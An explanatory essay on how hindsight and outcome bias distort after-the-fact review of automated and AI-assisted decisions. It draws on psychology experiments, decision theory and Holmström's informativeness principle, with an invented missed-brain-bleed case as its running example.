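# Hindsight and outcome bias in after-the-fact review of automated and assisted decisions

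## How can knowing the result distort a later review of a decision?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, after it has happened, as more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result, even when the reviewer has all the information the decision-maker had. Both can distort after-the-fact review, in which someone examines a decision after it has taken effect, usually knowing how it turned out. Courts, hospital panels, accident investigators, inspectors and regulators all carry out such reviews, and some of the decisions they now review were made by software or by people with its help.

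In an invented case, a man comes to an emergency department with a headache after a fall. The doctor orders a head CT scan, and an AI tool that checks for bleeding finds none. She reviews the images herself, sees no bleeding either, and sends him home. Two days later he returns, confused, and a new scan shows a bleed. A hospital panel opens the original scan, looks at the spot where the new one shows blood, and finds a faint smear.

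The panel knows that there was something to find, where it was, how it affected the patient, and that the tool's output was wrong. The doctor knew none of this. She had a stack of images in which there was probably nothing to see, and the tool had marked the scan clear, a result that is usually right.

*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) measured how often an AI tool missed bleeding on head scans. Radiologists at a British company that reads scans for hospitals remotely rechecked 1,315 scans the tool had processed. The tool had marked 1,150 of them as free of bleeding, and the auditors found a bleed in 16 of those. This gives a false omission rate, the share of negative findings that are wrong, of 1.4%. The auditors described at least half of the missed bleeds as small or tiny and none as significant. The figure is rough because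 a single auditor decided the result for each scan, and four of the paper's seven authors worked for the tool's maker.

The reliability of a clear result also depends heavily on who is being scanned. Damar, Yaman and Gokdemir (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, tested a different tool on 375 emergency patients in Turkey, of whom 235 had a bleed. That tool missed only 6% of the bleeds, compared with 14% for the tool in the British audit. Yet when it marked a scan clear, it was wrong about 10% of the time (14 scans out of 137), because bleeds were so common among these patients. A panel that wants to know how reliable a clear result was on the night therefore needs to know how common bleeds are among the patients the hospital scans, which the later scan can't show.

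If the doctor's hospital resembles the British ones, the chance of a bleed was about 1 in 70 before she opened the images. Her own search found nothing, which should have lowered the chance to perhaps 1 in 100.

### Good decisions and good results

Decision analysts insist on separating the quality of a decision from that of its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote one of them, Ward Edwards, who calls a decision "a bet", which one judges by the stakes and the odds.

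Baron and Hershey's best-known example is a 55-year-old man who has had to stop working because of a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. Surgery gives the man a 92% chance of about fifteen more years without the pain, which averages out at nearly fourteen years, compared with ten years in pain if he doesn't have it. Operating looks like a good decision, though not an obvious one. Baron and Hershey picked 8% to make the choice seem hard, and a patient who feared an early death most of all could reasonably refuse. In one version of the story the man dies during the operation, but his death doesn't change the odds at the time the physician decided.

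A bad decision that ends well can look like a good one. A colleague of the doctor in the invented case would clearly be making a bad decision if he signed off scans unopened whenever the tool marked them clear. Yet on the British figures he would have been right about 1,134 of 1,150 patients, and anyone who judged him by his results would think him an excellent reader of scans.

Baron and Hershey argue that reviewers should not count the result, because information that arrives only after a decision could not have helped anyone make it. If the panel used its knowledge of the result to advise the doctor to "keep in the patients who are bleeding", the advice would not help her, because she is trying to find out which patients are bleeding. She could have followed advice to look again at a particular region of the scan after a fall, but that advice would have to rest on what falls generally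 do, and it would be equally good if this patient had been fine.

### Two ways for the result to get in

Two members of the panel might both mark the doctor down. One says that, given the original scan and the tool's clear result, the chance of a bleed on the night was 1 in 5. If it really had been that high, sending the man home would have been careless, but his estimate has changed because he knows the result, which is hindsight bias. The other accepts that the chance was 1 in 100 and agrees that the doctor searched the images properly. She shows outcome bias, because her estimate is sound but she still gives a lower mark than she would have given if the patient had stayed well.

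Baron and Hershey describe two ways an outcome can affect how people evaluate a decision. Learning the outcome can change how probable people think it was, which then changes their evaluation, or it can affect the evaluation directly. To isolate the direct effect, they told subjects the probabilities, as in the bypass case, and varied only the outcome. Subjects still rated decisions higher when they ended well. In real reviews both effects can occur at once, and the distortions add up. Including the correct error rate in the file gives the man who guessed 1 in 5 something to check his guess against, but it doesn't correct the direct effect on his colleague, who already believes that rate.

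Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three levels of hindsight bias: misremembering one's own earlier forecast, believing that the event was bound to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. Panel members who made no forecast cannot misremember one, but they are prone to feeling that the bleed was always going to show and that they would have caught it.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that introduced the standard experiments, named this sense of inevitability "creeping determinism". Fischhoff reported that people were largely unaware that their own judgment had changed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat his experiments. If Fischhoff is right about awareness, a reviewer's sincere claim to have ignored the result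 is weak evidence that she did.

The neutral term "outcome effect" covers any change in a reviewer's judgment that comes from knowing the result, whether or not the change is justified. It can be justified when the reviewer has little other information about the decision, because a bad result is then reasonable evidence of a bad decision.

### Who knew what

To tell a justified outcome effect from a bias, one has to ask what each side knew. Baron and Hershey sort information about possible outcomes and their probabilities into three classes:

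- **Actor Information** is what only the decision-maker knew, at the time of deciding. In the scan case this might be that the patient was joking with the nurse, or seemed slow to answer, if the doctor noticed it and never wrote it down.
- **Judge Information** is what only the reviewer knows, at the time of the review. Here it is the later scan and the patient's return.
- **Joint Information** is what both have: the original images, the tool's output, the doctor's written report.

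To test for outcome bias, they leave the class of Actor Information empty by giving the reviewer everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, and then add the result. The result can no longer be a clue to something only the decision-maker knew, so any effect it has on the rating is bias. Real files seldom contain everything the decision-maker knew. If a doctor wrote only three lines at four in the morning, the panel has to guess what else she saw, and it is hard to do that without thinking of the bleed.

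A reviewer should judge a decision-maker on the decision-time information, which covers what she knew and what she could have known when deciding. Roese and Vohs note that in many countries a court may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. The standard has to include what they could have known, because otherwise a doctor could escape blame by not looking. But hindsight can distort a reviewer's judgment of what someone could have known. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Roese and Vohs describe a malpractice suit over a tumour that a physician did not see in an X-ray. The film looks fine to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has a later film in which the growth is unmistakable, testifies that his colleague should have seen it in the earlier one. He may accept the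 legal standard and still misapply it, because he can no longer look at the early film as someone who does not know where the tumour is.

The later film is good evidence for the physician treating the patient now. Roese and Vohs write that knowledge gained in hindsight is useful for present and future action, but may mislead a reviewer judging how skilfully someone acted without it.

### Checking before and checking after

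The hospital could have required another doctor to confirm the reading before the patient left. Prior approval is a check like this, which a decision must pass before it takes effect. The confirming doctor might be tired or trust the tool too much, but the result could not bias her because it would not have happened yet.

Writers on AI oversight use other terms for much the same contrast. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) calls a person "in the loop" if every decision needs their involvement, and "on the loop" if they can step in but need not take part in every one. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls the periodic review of logs or audits "asynchronous" oversight, as opposed to watching a system in real time.

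In a paper on human oversight of automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says real-time oversight may be the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. The paper also warns that adding a human does not guarantee better outcomes. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, someone who clicks "approve" on every case without real judgment is not overseeing anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can approve each action of an AI agent, meaning software that plans and acts by itself across a long task. People can still review the agent's overall performance, but only if they have a record of what it did. So as agents take on more work, more checking will fall to people who may already know how things turned out.

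The scan example involved an assisted decision, in which a person decided after seeing a system's output. In an automated decision, the system decides and acts without a person deciding the case. Online platforms moderate much of their content this way. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law, points out that the EU's Digital Services Act brings qualified staff into the process only after the system has decided.

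An automated decision can be easier to reconstruct than a doctor's, at least in principle. If the operator logged the inputs, the output and the software version, the reviewer can have everything the system had. A doctor, though, has impressions that no log contains. She also chose whether to follow the tool (decide as it advised) or override it (decide against its advice), and the later scan shows whether the tool's advice and her decision were right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which mock jurors considered a case like this. A radiologist had missed a brain bleed, which an AI tool found in some versions of the case and missed in others.

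### What follows for the person reviewed

The consequences of a review vary widely. At the British scan-reading company, an auditor who disagrees with the original report raises a discrepancy, and the report goes back for another look. A court can find a doctor liable. Roese and Vohs describe a manager who hired someone with solid credentials. After he did badly, her superiors looked back and found "warning signs", and she got a poor annual evaluation because of that one hire. Regulators can act against the system instead of the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists retraining, recertification and withdrawal of approval among their options.

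Baron and Hershey think judging decisions by their results is fairly harmless in ordinary life, but they worry about it when the verdict can bring severe punishment, as in a malpractice suit. The person under review may not contest the verdict much. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), the bias makes people unduly harsh on themselves as well as on others, because they imagine they knew things that only came out later. If the doctor looks at the original scan again and tells the panel she should have seen the smear, the later scan may have influenced her admission as much as it influenced the panel's opinion.

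Results also influence who gets reviewed. Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Hospital panels likewise have little reason to call in a doctor whose patients are fine. The colleague who never opens the scans that the tool marks clear would miss a bleed in roughly one of every 70, and some of those bleeds would be too small for anyone to notice. He could do this for a long time before a panel asked him about it.

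## How large are hindsight and outcome bias in experiments, and what causes them?

When a panel reviews a doctor's decision after seeing a later scan, nobody can say how much the scan changed the panel's opinion, because the panel never judged the doctor without it. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read versions of the same case that differ only in the ending. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the ending caused the difference.

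### Fischhoff's experiments

In Fischhoff's first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The Gurkhas were few but brave and used to fighting in the mountains, while the older British commanders had learned to fight on the plains. Below the passage were four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage and the list of outcomes. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. The sentence named a different outcome for each group, so three of the four groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, based on the passage.

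Students who were given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57%. The figure for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events. In all 24 such comparisons, people who thought an outcome had happened rated it more probable than people who were given no ending. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, and the effect appeared for false endings as well as true ones.

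Only about 2% of readers called the outcome certain. Fischhoff also expressed the effect in odds and found that learning of an outcome roughly doubled its judged odds. The odds grew more for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand.

By this measure, the panel member who put the chance of a bleed at 1 in 5, when it had been 1 in 100, is an extreme case. He multiplied the odds by about 25, while the largest average increase in Fischhoff's experiment was a factor of 3.5. A typical shift would have taken him from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50, which would hardly count against the doctor. However, the least expected outcome in Fischhoff's experiment started at 6%, so his figures don't show how far estimates move for events as rare as missed bleeds.

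In Fischhoff's next two experiments, students who had been told an ending overestimated its likelihood even when asked to answer as someone who didn't know it. This makes the effect harder to defend as reasonable learning, though Fischhoff accepted that someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare and perhaps ought to raise her estimate. In one experiment, 80 students who had been told an ending tried to answer as they would have without it. Their answers could be checked, at least on average, against those of a group who had not been told an ending. They overestimated the reported outcome by 9.2 points, not reliably less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In the other, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and those who had been told an ending guessed 8.7 points too high. A review panel has much the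 same task when it asks what a reasonable doctor would have thought at the time.

The ending also changed which facts readers thought mattered. The passage said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Readers who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. When Fischhoff asked people to ignore the ending, they still rated the facts to fit it, and so claimed to have seen in advance a pattern they had learned only from the ending.

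### How big is hindsight bias?

The replications that FORRT lists have widely different results. Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found an average effect of d = 0.60. Here d is the gap between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between hindsight and foresight. When they pooled all their comparisons, d was 0.12. The other failed replication on the list, from 2024, reports its result in almost the same words as the Brazilian study, so the two may share a sample, in which case the list contains one success and only one independent failure.

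A meta-analysis gives a steadier estimate because it pools the results of many studies. An early one, by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham in 1991, found an average correlation of r = .17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely. That is equivalent to a d of about 0.35, which falls between the results of the two replications. If one person who knew the outcome and one who didn't were picked at random, the one who knew would give the higher estimate about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

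Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called this effect small and suggested that the bias may be less worrying than researchers had assumed. They also estimated how many people would decide differently because of it. The minimum was zero, and the maximum was between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. An effect of this size matters most in close cases. For example, if a panel would criticise a doctor for ignoring a risk of 10% or more, raising its estimate from 7% to 13% changes the verdict, but raising it from 30% to 40% does not.

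The average also covers very different tasks. "Almanac" questions, such as how far Minneapolis is from Chicago, can produce unusually large effects, and answering them isn't much like reviewing a decision.

Roese and Vohs conclude that expertise does not always protect against hindsight bias. They suggest it might help because experts make better forecasts, which leaves less room for the result to shift them, and may remember those forecasts more reliably. The 1991 meta-analysis found less hindsight bias among experts, but Guilbault and colleagues, who in 2004 analysed a larger set of studies with a tighter definition of expertise, found no relation. The later analysis seems the better guide for a hospital panel, whose members made no forecast of their own and so cannot benefit from remembering one well.

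### How big is outcome bias?

Baron and Hershey's first experiment had only 20 participants, all students at the University of Pennsylvania. The students rated 15 medical decisions, including the bypass operation, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to -3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with 0 meaning that the decision and its opposite were equally good. Most of the cases came in pairs that differed only in outcome, and each student rated both cases in a pair, placed well apart in the list.

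On average, the students rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it ended well. When the physician chose the bypass and it succeeded, his decision averaged 0.85, close to "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too". When the patient died, it averaged -0.05, no better than refusing the operation. The students gave both endings the same rating in 46% of the pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. When the ratings differed, the good ending was rated higher nearly five times as often as the bad one.

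Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight were confident that the outcome had not influenced them, yet all four had given higher ratings to cases that ended well, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

Baron and Hershey's later experiments make two other explanations less likely: that the students took "bad decision" to mean a decision that turned out badly, or that they suspected the physician knew more than they had been told. In one experiment, 40 people rated choices about simple gambles. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel, and he knew nothing that the raters did not. On a scale from -30 to 30, choosing the gamble scored 7.5 when he won and -6.5 when he lost. The result affected ratings even when he refused the gamble. Taking the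 safe $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

In another experiment, subjects predicted how competent a physician would be in future, as if patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. In the story, someone else performed the operation, so a death could not be evidence that the physician was a poor surgeon. Baron and Hershey also left out the ratings of anyone who thought the outcome should count. The remaining bias was only about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

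In their last experiment, the better decision had the worse result. A student had bet on drawing a red card, first from a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix of colours, then from an ordinary deck that was half red. Drawing red from the mystery deck is some evidence that it holds a lot of red cards, which is a reason to stay with it, and drawing black is a reason to switch. A student who lost and then switched had therefore decided better than one who won and then switched. Most subjects did not take this into account when asked whether they would let the student choose for them again. After two wins, 13 became more willing and 1 less willing; after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. About half in each group did not change their minds.

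Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Each person saw only one ending, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. Participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The effect was large, with d = 1.10 when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had.

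These figures come from a single scenario, in which the original students had also reacted strongly when the physician decided, so they shouldn't stand for outcome bias in general. The average rating after a failure was still above zero, so people leaned towards approving of the operation, though they disagreed with each other much more than people who read about a success. Because nobody rated the decision without being told the outcome, the study can't show whether failure lowers ratings, which would mean hospitals judge doctors with unlucky patients too harshly, or success raises them, which would mean hospitals judge lucky doctors too leniently.

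The online participants also differed from the students Baron and Hershey asked, nearly all of whom had said that the outcome should not count. Only 44 online participants said that one should definitely or probably ignore the outcome when evaluating the decision, and most of the others said that it should count. Those 44 showed the bias too (d = 0.64), though the estimate is rough because the group is so small. Some of those who said the outcome should count may have been defending a rating they had just given, because the question came afterwards. But if they meant it, asking them to ignore the outcome would mean asking them to drop a standard they believe in.

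Aiyer and colleagues added questions about responsibility and about what other people would do. Participants held the decision-maker more responsible for a success than for a failure. This surprised the researchers because earlier work on accidents had found that people assign more responsibility for worse results. Participants who had read that the operation succeeded were also more likely to think that most people would choose it. In an exploratory analysis, this belief about other people accounted for roughly 15% of the outcome bias, while responsibility and the stated importance of outcomes accounted for no detectable part. The researchers warn against reading much into this, but it suggests that some of what looks like pure outcome bias may come from a sense that other people would have seen the result coming.

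### Why results look predictable afterwards

Roese and Vohs trace each of their three levels of hindsight bias to different causes. The first level concerns memory. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

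Forgetting explains part of hindsight bias. According to Roese and Vohs, a bigger part comes from "knowledge updating", in which new information strengthens the memories that agree with it and leaves the others inactive. They describe an experiment by Carli in which people read about a romantic encounter and some were told that it ended in rape. A week later, those people misremembered details of the story in ways that fit that ending. A reviewer who reads a file after learning the result could likewise misremember its contents, even if she never made a forecast.

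Updating is also how people learn, so it is hard to suppress. In a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues, *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, people estimated values for a set of objects and later tried to recall their estimates. The bias appeared even when they had learned only the true values of other objects of the same type in between. Their estimates for new objects also improved. On this account, the radiologist who learns most from seeing a missed bleed may also find it hardest to reconstruct what she would have thought before.

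People come to believe that an event had to happen mainly by explaining it. They look for a story that connects the event to what came before it, and a better story produces a greater bias. A surprising result can also strengthen the bias, but only if they find an explanation that removes the surprise. In the scan case, the explanation is easy to find. A man falls, his head hurts, and he has a bleed. The same fall and headache far more often lead to nothing, which is easy to forget when working back from the bleed. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost. He also suggested that people may start from a probability of 100%, because the event happened, and then fail to lower it enough.

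People's belief that they could have foreseen an event depends partly on how easily they can explain it, because they mistake that ease for certainty. In several studies that Roese and Vohs describe, people asked for two explanations of what happened showed more hindsight bias than those asked for ten. Ten explanations are hard to find, and the difficulty made the event seem less foreseeable. When the experimenters encouraged people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room, this effect disappeared.

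People also have motives for believing they could have foreseen an event, because they like the world to be orderly and like to think well of themselves. Several studies found less hindsight bias after bad results than after good ones, but others found more. Roese and Vohs think control may explain the difference. People who felt in charge protect themselves by saying nobody could have seen the result coming, while bystanders flatter themselves by saying they knew it all along. Supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu, for instance, showed more hindsight bias about his 1999 election defeat than his opponents did. If this explanation is right, the panel is the most likely to exaggerate what the doctor could have foreseen, and the doctor has a motive to understate it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* that the bias makes people too harsh on themselves,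 which would better fit the doctor who admits she should have seen the smear. The 1991 meta-analysis concluded that motives were probably not the main cause.

Roese and Vohs call the evidence for separating their three levels sparse. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff's review of the field, does not reduce the bias to one mechanism. Psychologists have linked it to cognitive, social, perceptual and emotional processes, and have found it in many real settings as well as in the laboratory. Fischhoff reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, as one would expect if it largely arises before they notice it.

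### Why results change the mark

Outcome bias needs a further explanation because it appears even when the reviewer knows the true odds. One possibility is that the outcome makes some arguments more salient than others. For example, a patient's death during surgery draws attention to the risk of death, which was always an argument against operating. That argument still stands out when the reviewer tries to weigh them all afresh.

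Baron and Hershey tested this by asking 41 students to rate the importance of each argument for and against a decision. When a physician had chosen surgery, the students gave more weight to the arguments for it after a success and to the arguments against it after a failure. But there was no reliable shift when the patient had made the choice or when the decision was about a diagnostic test, although outcome bias appeared in both cases. Baron and Hershey could not explain the discrepancy, and concluded that salience was at most part of the cause.

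Comments from Baron and Hershey's subjects suggest other causes. Some treated luck as a lasting trait, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Others followed the rule that results show how well someone decided. Baron and Hershey think people carry this rule over from ordinary life to cases where they have been told everything. A rater might also doubt that she has been told everything, and suspect after a death that the physician had missed some sign.

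A bad result can increase blame directly, or it can do so by making the result seem to have been more likely. Baron and Hershey's experiments can't separate these effects because they held the probabilities fixed, but Baron and Hershey discuss an experiment published by Mitchell and Kalb in 1981 that measured both judged probability and responsibility. Nurses read about another nurse's mistake, such as leaving a bed rail down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others nothing happened. The nurses who read about a fall judged it more probable and held the other nurse more responsible. But among nurses who had read the same ending, those who thought a fall more probable did not hold her significantly more responsible. Mitchell and Kalb took this to mean that judged probability did not explain the extra blame.

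Baron and Hershey are more cautious about that result. A fall may be evidence that the patient was restless, which the nurse on duty could have known. People can also reasonably hold someone more responsible for worse harm without thinking their decision was worse.

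## When is it reasonable to judge a decision by its result?

When a patient falls out of bed because a nurse left the rail down, the fall can be a fair clue that the nurse knew he was restless. A supervisor who wasn't on the ward and has no notes would lose evidence by ignoring it. Baron and Hershey accept this use of results, especially when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead the reviewer about what she knew.

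### How much a bad result proves

How much a bad result should count against a decision depends on how much more often bad results follow careless decisions than careful ones. Suppose 20% of the doctors in a hospital are careless, and bad results follow 10% of careless decisions and 5% of careful ones. If 1,000 such doctors make one decision each, the 200 careless doctors produce 20 bad results and the 800 careful ones produce 40. A panel that knows only that a decision ended badly should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that the doctor was careless from 20% to 33% (20 out of 60), but still conclude that she was probably careful.

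A longer record provides more evidence about how carefully someone makes decisions. Suppose one doctor has had 10 bad results in 100 decisions, that she is either careful every time or careless every time, and that each result is independent of the others. Each bad result doubles the odds that she is careless, because bad results are twice as common after careless decisions. Each good result lowers the odds by about 5%. The 10 bad results together multiply the odds by 1,024, but the 90 good results reduce that factor to about 8. The odds therefore rise from 1 to 4 to roughly 2 to 1, or a 66% chance that she is careless.

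The calculation depends heavily on the good results. If the panel looked only at the ten decisions that went wrong, because nobody had complained about the others, it would put the chance that she was careless above 99%. If seven out of 100 decisions had gone wrong, the chance would be about 17%, slightly lower than before anyone looked at her record.

The answer also depends on how risky her patients were. If they were twice as risky as her colleagues' patients, careful decisions would end badly 10% of the time and careless ones 20%. Her ten bad results in 100 would then match the expected rate for a careful doctor, and the chance that she was careless would fall below 1%.

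Psychologists have disagreed about whether it is a mistake to judge a decision by its result. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research on the practice for failing to show that it was a bias. Lipshitz (1995) replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of concluding that it has rained because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet.

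In the hospital example, careless decisions go wrong more often, but it would be a fallacy to conclude that a decision that went wrong was probably careless. The bad result is still evidence of carelessness, so a reviewer who raises the estimated chance of carelessness from 20% to 33% commits no fallacy. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by results without first settling whether doing so is a bias, and that argument is harder to dispute.

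### What the result adds to the record

Economists have studied a similar problem about pay. A "principal", such as an employer, hires an "agent" whose effort she cannot see. She sees only what he produces, which depends partly on luck. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, concluded that further information can improve their contract if and only if it adds something about what the agent did, beyond what she can already tell from the information she has. This is now called the informativeness principle.

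In symbols, let *a* be the agent's action, *x* what the principal already observes and *y* the new information. Then *y* is worthless when

f(x, y | a) = g(x | a) × h(y | x).

The last term, the probability of *y* given *x*, does not depend on the agent's action *a*. A principal who knows *x* therefore learns nothing more about the action from *y*. For a review panel, *x* is the record of the decision and *y* is the result. The panel has reason to use the result only if, given the record, the probability of that result still depends on how careful the doctor was.

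Holmström's informativeness principle holds that even very noisy information is worth using if it costs nothing to get and apply. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in this branch of economics. Holmström's proof needed a technical assumption about how agents choose their effort, and the 2018 paper gives a condition that works without it.

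One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can break down because of a part he maintains or because of one he doesn't. If the owner can find out which part failed, she should pay him more when it wasn't his. He can't control the other part, but knowing whether it failed takes some of the luck out of his evaluation. In the hospital example, knowing how risky a doctor's patients are takes some of the luck out of the doctor's evaluation in the same way.

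Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives another example, burglary insurance. Suppose a homeowner's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes. A break-in is then evidence of carelessness, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. The insurer should therefore charge the homeowner a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss, however large.

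A panel reviewing a missed bleed could reason the same way. How carefully the doctor reads the scan affects whether she notices the bleed. If it doesn't affect what happens to the patient after a miss, the panel should draw the same conclusion about her carefulness whether he recovers or dies. The size of the bleed on the original scan is relevant, though, because a careful doctor seldom misses a big one.

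Now suppose the hospital's software logged that she opened every image and spent the usual time on each, and she explained in her report what she looked for and ruled out. If this proves she was careful, the chance of carelessness is zero, the bad result can't raise it, and hers was one of the 5% of careful decisions that end badly. Most records prove less. If the record only cuts the chance of carelessness from 20% to 2%, the bad result should raise it to about 4%.

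Holmström also describes principals who save money by gathering further information only when the result is bad enough. A hospital does this when it pulls the logs only after a patient returns. It uses the result to choose which cases to open, and can then use a good enough record to determine whether the doctor was careful.

### Logs, opaque models and repeated choices

When an operator has logged an automated decision in full, a reviewer doesn't need to guess from the result what information the system had. Stated reasons also help if they are the ones that produced the decision, but a person or a language model can write a careful explanation for a choice that was made carelessly. When the log is missing, the reviewer has to infer more from the result and can fairly give it more weight. This is especially true if the operator chose which records to keep, because it could have left out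 embarrassing ones.

Even a complete log may not show whether an opaque model's output was reasonable. Suppose a tool gives a scan a 3% chance of showing a bleed. The reviewer can confirm that the tool produced this score from these images, but she may be able to judge whether 3% was sensible only by comparing many such scores with what happened later. If about 3% of the scans with that score turn out to show a bleed, the score was sound on average, and any single bleed among them is consistent with it.

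The more results a reviewer already has, the less one more should change her view. One more miss among the 1,150 clear results in the British audit would have raised the false omission rate from 1.39% to 1.48%. For a new tool with 20 clear results and no known misses, a miss on the next clear result would raise the rate from zero to nearly 5%. The new tool resembles the mystery deck in Baron and Hershey's card experiment.

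Many systems are also deterministic: the same input always gives the same output. A tired doctor who overlooks a smear on a scan might spot it the next day, but a deterministic tool will miss it every time it processes that scan, and may well miss similar ones. A single miss therefore gives the developer a specific fault to investigate. The developer can run the version that made the error on a thousand similar scans and measure how often it fails.

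Releasing the old version may still have been reasonable. If the developer had tested it properly, found that 1.4% of its clear results were wrong and told hospitals so, everyone involved expected some misses. A new version that catches the smear reflects what the developer has learned since. But the developer will have the reports of missed bleeds when it makes its next decision. If it keeps selling the old version after a dozen reports of the same error, a reviewer can count those reports against it.

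### When an outcome effect is a bias

To call a reviewer biased, we need some idea of how an unbiased reviewer would have judged the same file. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, apply this idea to experiments by asking whether a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best answer from the information participants were given. That person would need to know the options, the possible states of the world, how the experimenters would score the answers, and enough about the probabilities. The best answer is the best one given that information, so someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast is bad hasn't made a mistake if it stays dry.

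Hullman and colleagues applied the test to 46 studies of people making decisions with AI help, published between 2018 and 2021. It was applicable to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment, and another four didn't report enough detail to tell.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights, helped by a model that predicts delays. The participants are told that the model is right 80% of the time, but not how common delays are, and it isn't clear to them what its confidence score measures. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't calculate the chance of a delay from this information. The study's researchers then count how often people followed the model when it was wrong, and call this over-reliance.

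Counting errors this way means judging decisions by their results. Some studies define appropriate reliance as agreeing with an AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. By that definition, the doctor with the head scan relied on the tool inappropriately simply because there was a bleed. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised study without the missing information can still show that an AI made people more accurate, but it can't show that the people without the AI decided badly.

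Their test is stricter than a study of outcome bias needs. In the bypass case, the students knew the odds but not how much the patient valued a longer life compared with relief from pain, so there was no single correct rating. But the physician's decision deserved the same rating in both versions of the story, whatever that rating was. This argument holds as long as raters learn nothing new about the decision from the ending and understand that they are to rate the decision alone. The second condition is less certain, because most of the online participants in Aiyer and colleagues' replication said that the outcome should count. Some of them may have been rating something other than the decision alone.

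Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, ran an experiment in which the result could not reveal anything hidden. Agents spent their own money to improve a principal's chance of winning a prize, and a random draw then decided whether the principal won. The principal saw exactly how much the agent had spent and could pay to punish the agent. Principals punished bad luck as heavily as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. People recruited online, who had no stake in the prize, punished bad luck just as heavily. When principals had to decide before they learned the result, their punishments were twice as responsive to effort.

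Brownback and Kuhn suspected that luck was changing what people believed about the agents. They showed other participants one round and asked them to guess the agent's average effort across all his rounds. Bad luck lowered the guesses as much as a drop of 0.25 standard deviations in the observed effort would. The participants were clearly mistaken, because the draw revealed nothing about the agent. But luck affected their guesses much less than it affected punishment, so false beliefs about effort probably explain only part of that effect.

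### Blame that follows harm

A principal who punished an unlucky agent might say he thought someone should be punished for the loss of the prize, and that he wasn't estimating the agent's effort. On this view, blame for a decision is separate from the decision's quality and can properly depend on the harm done.

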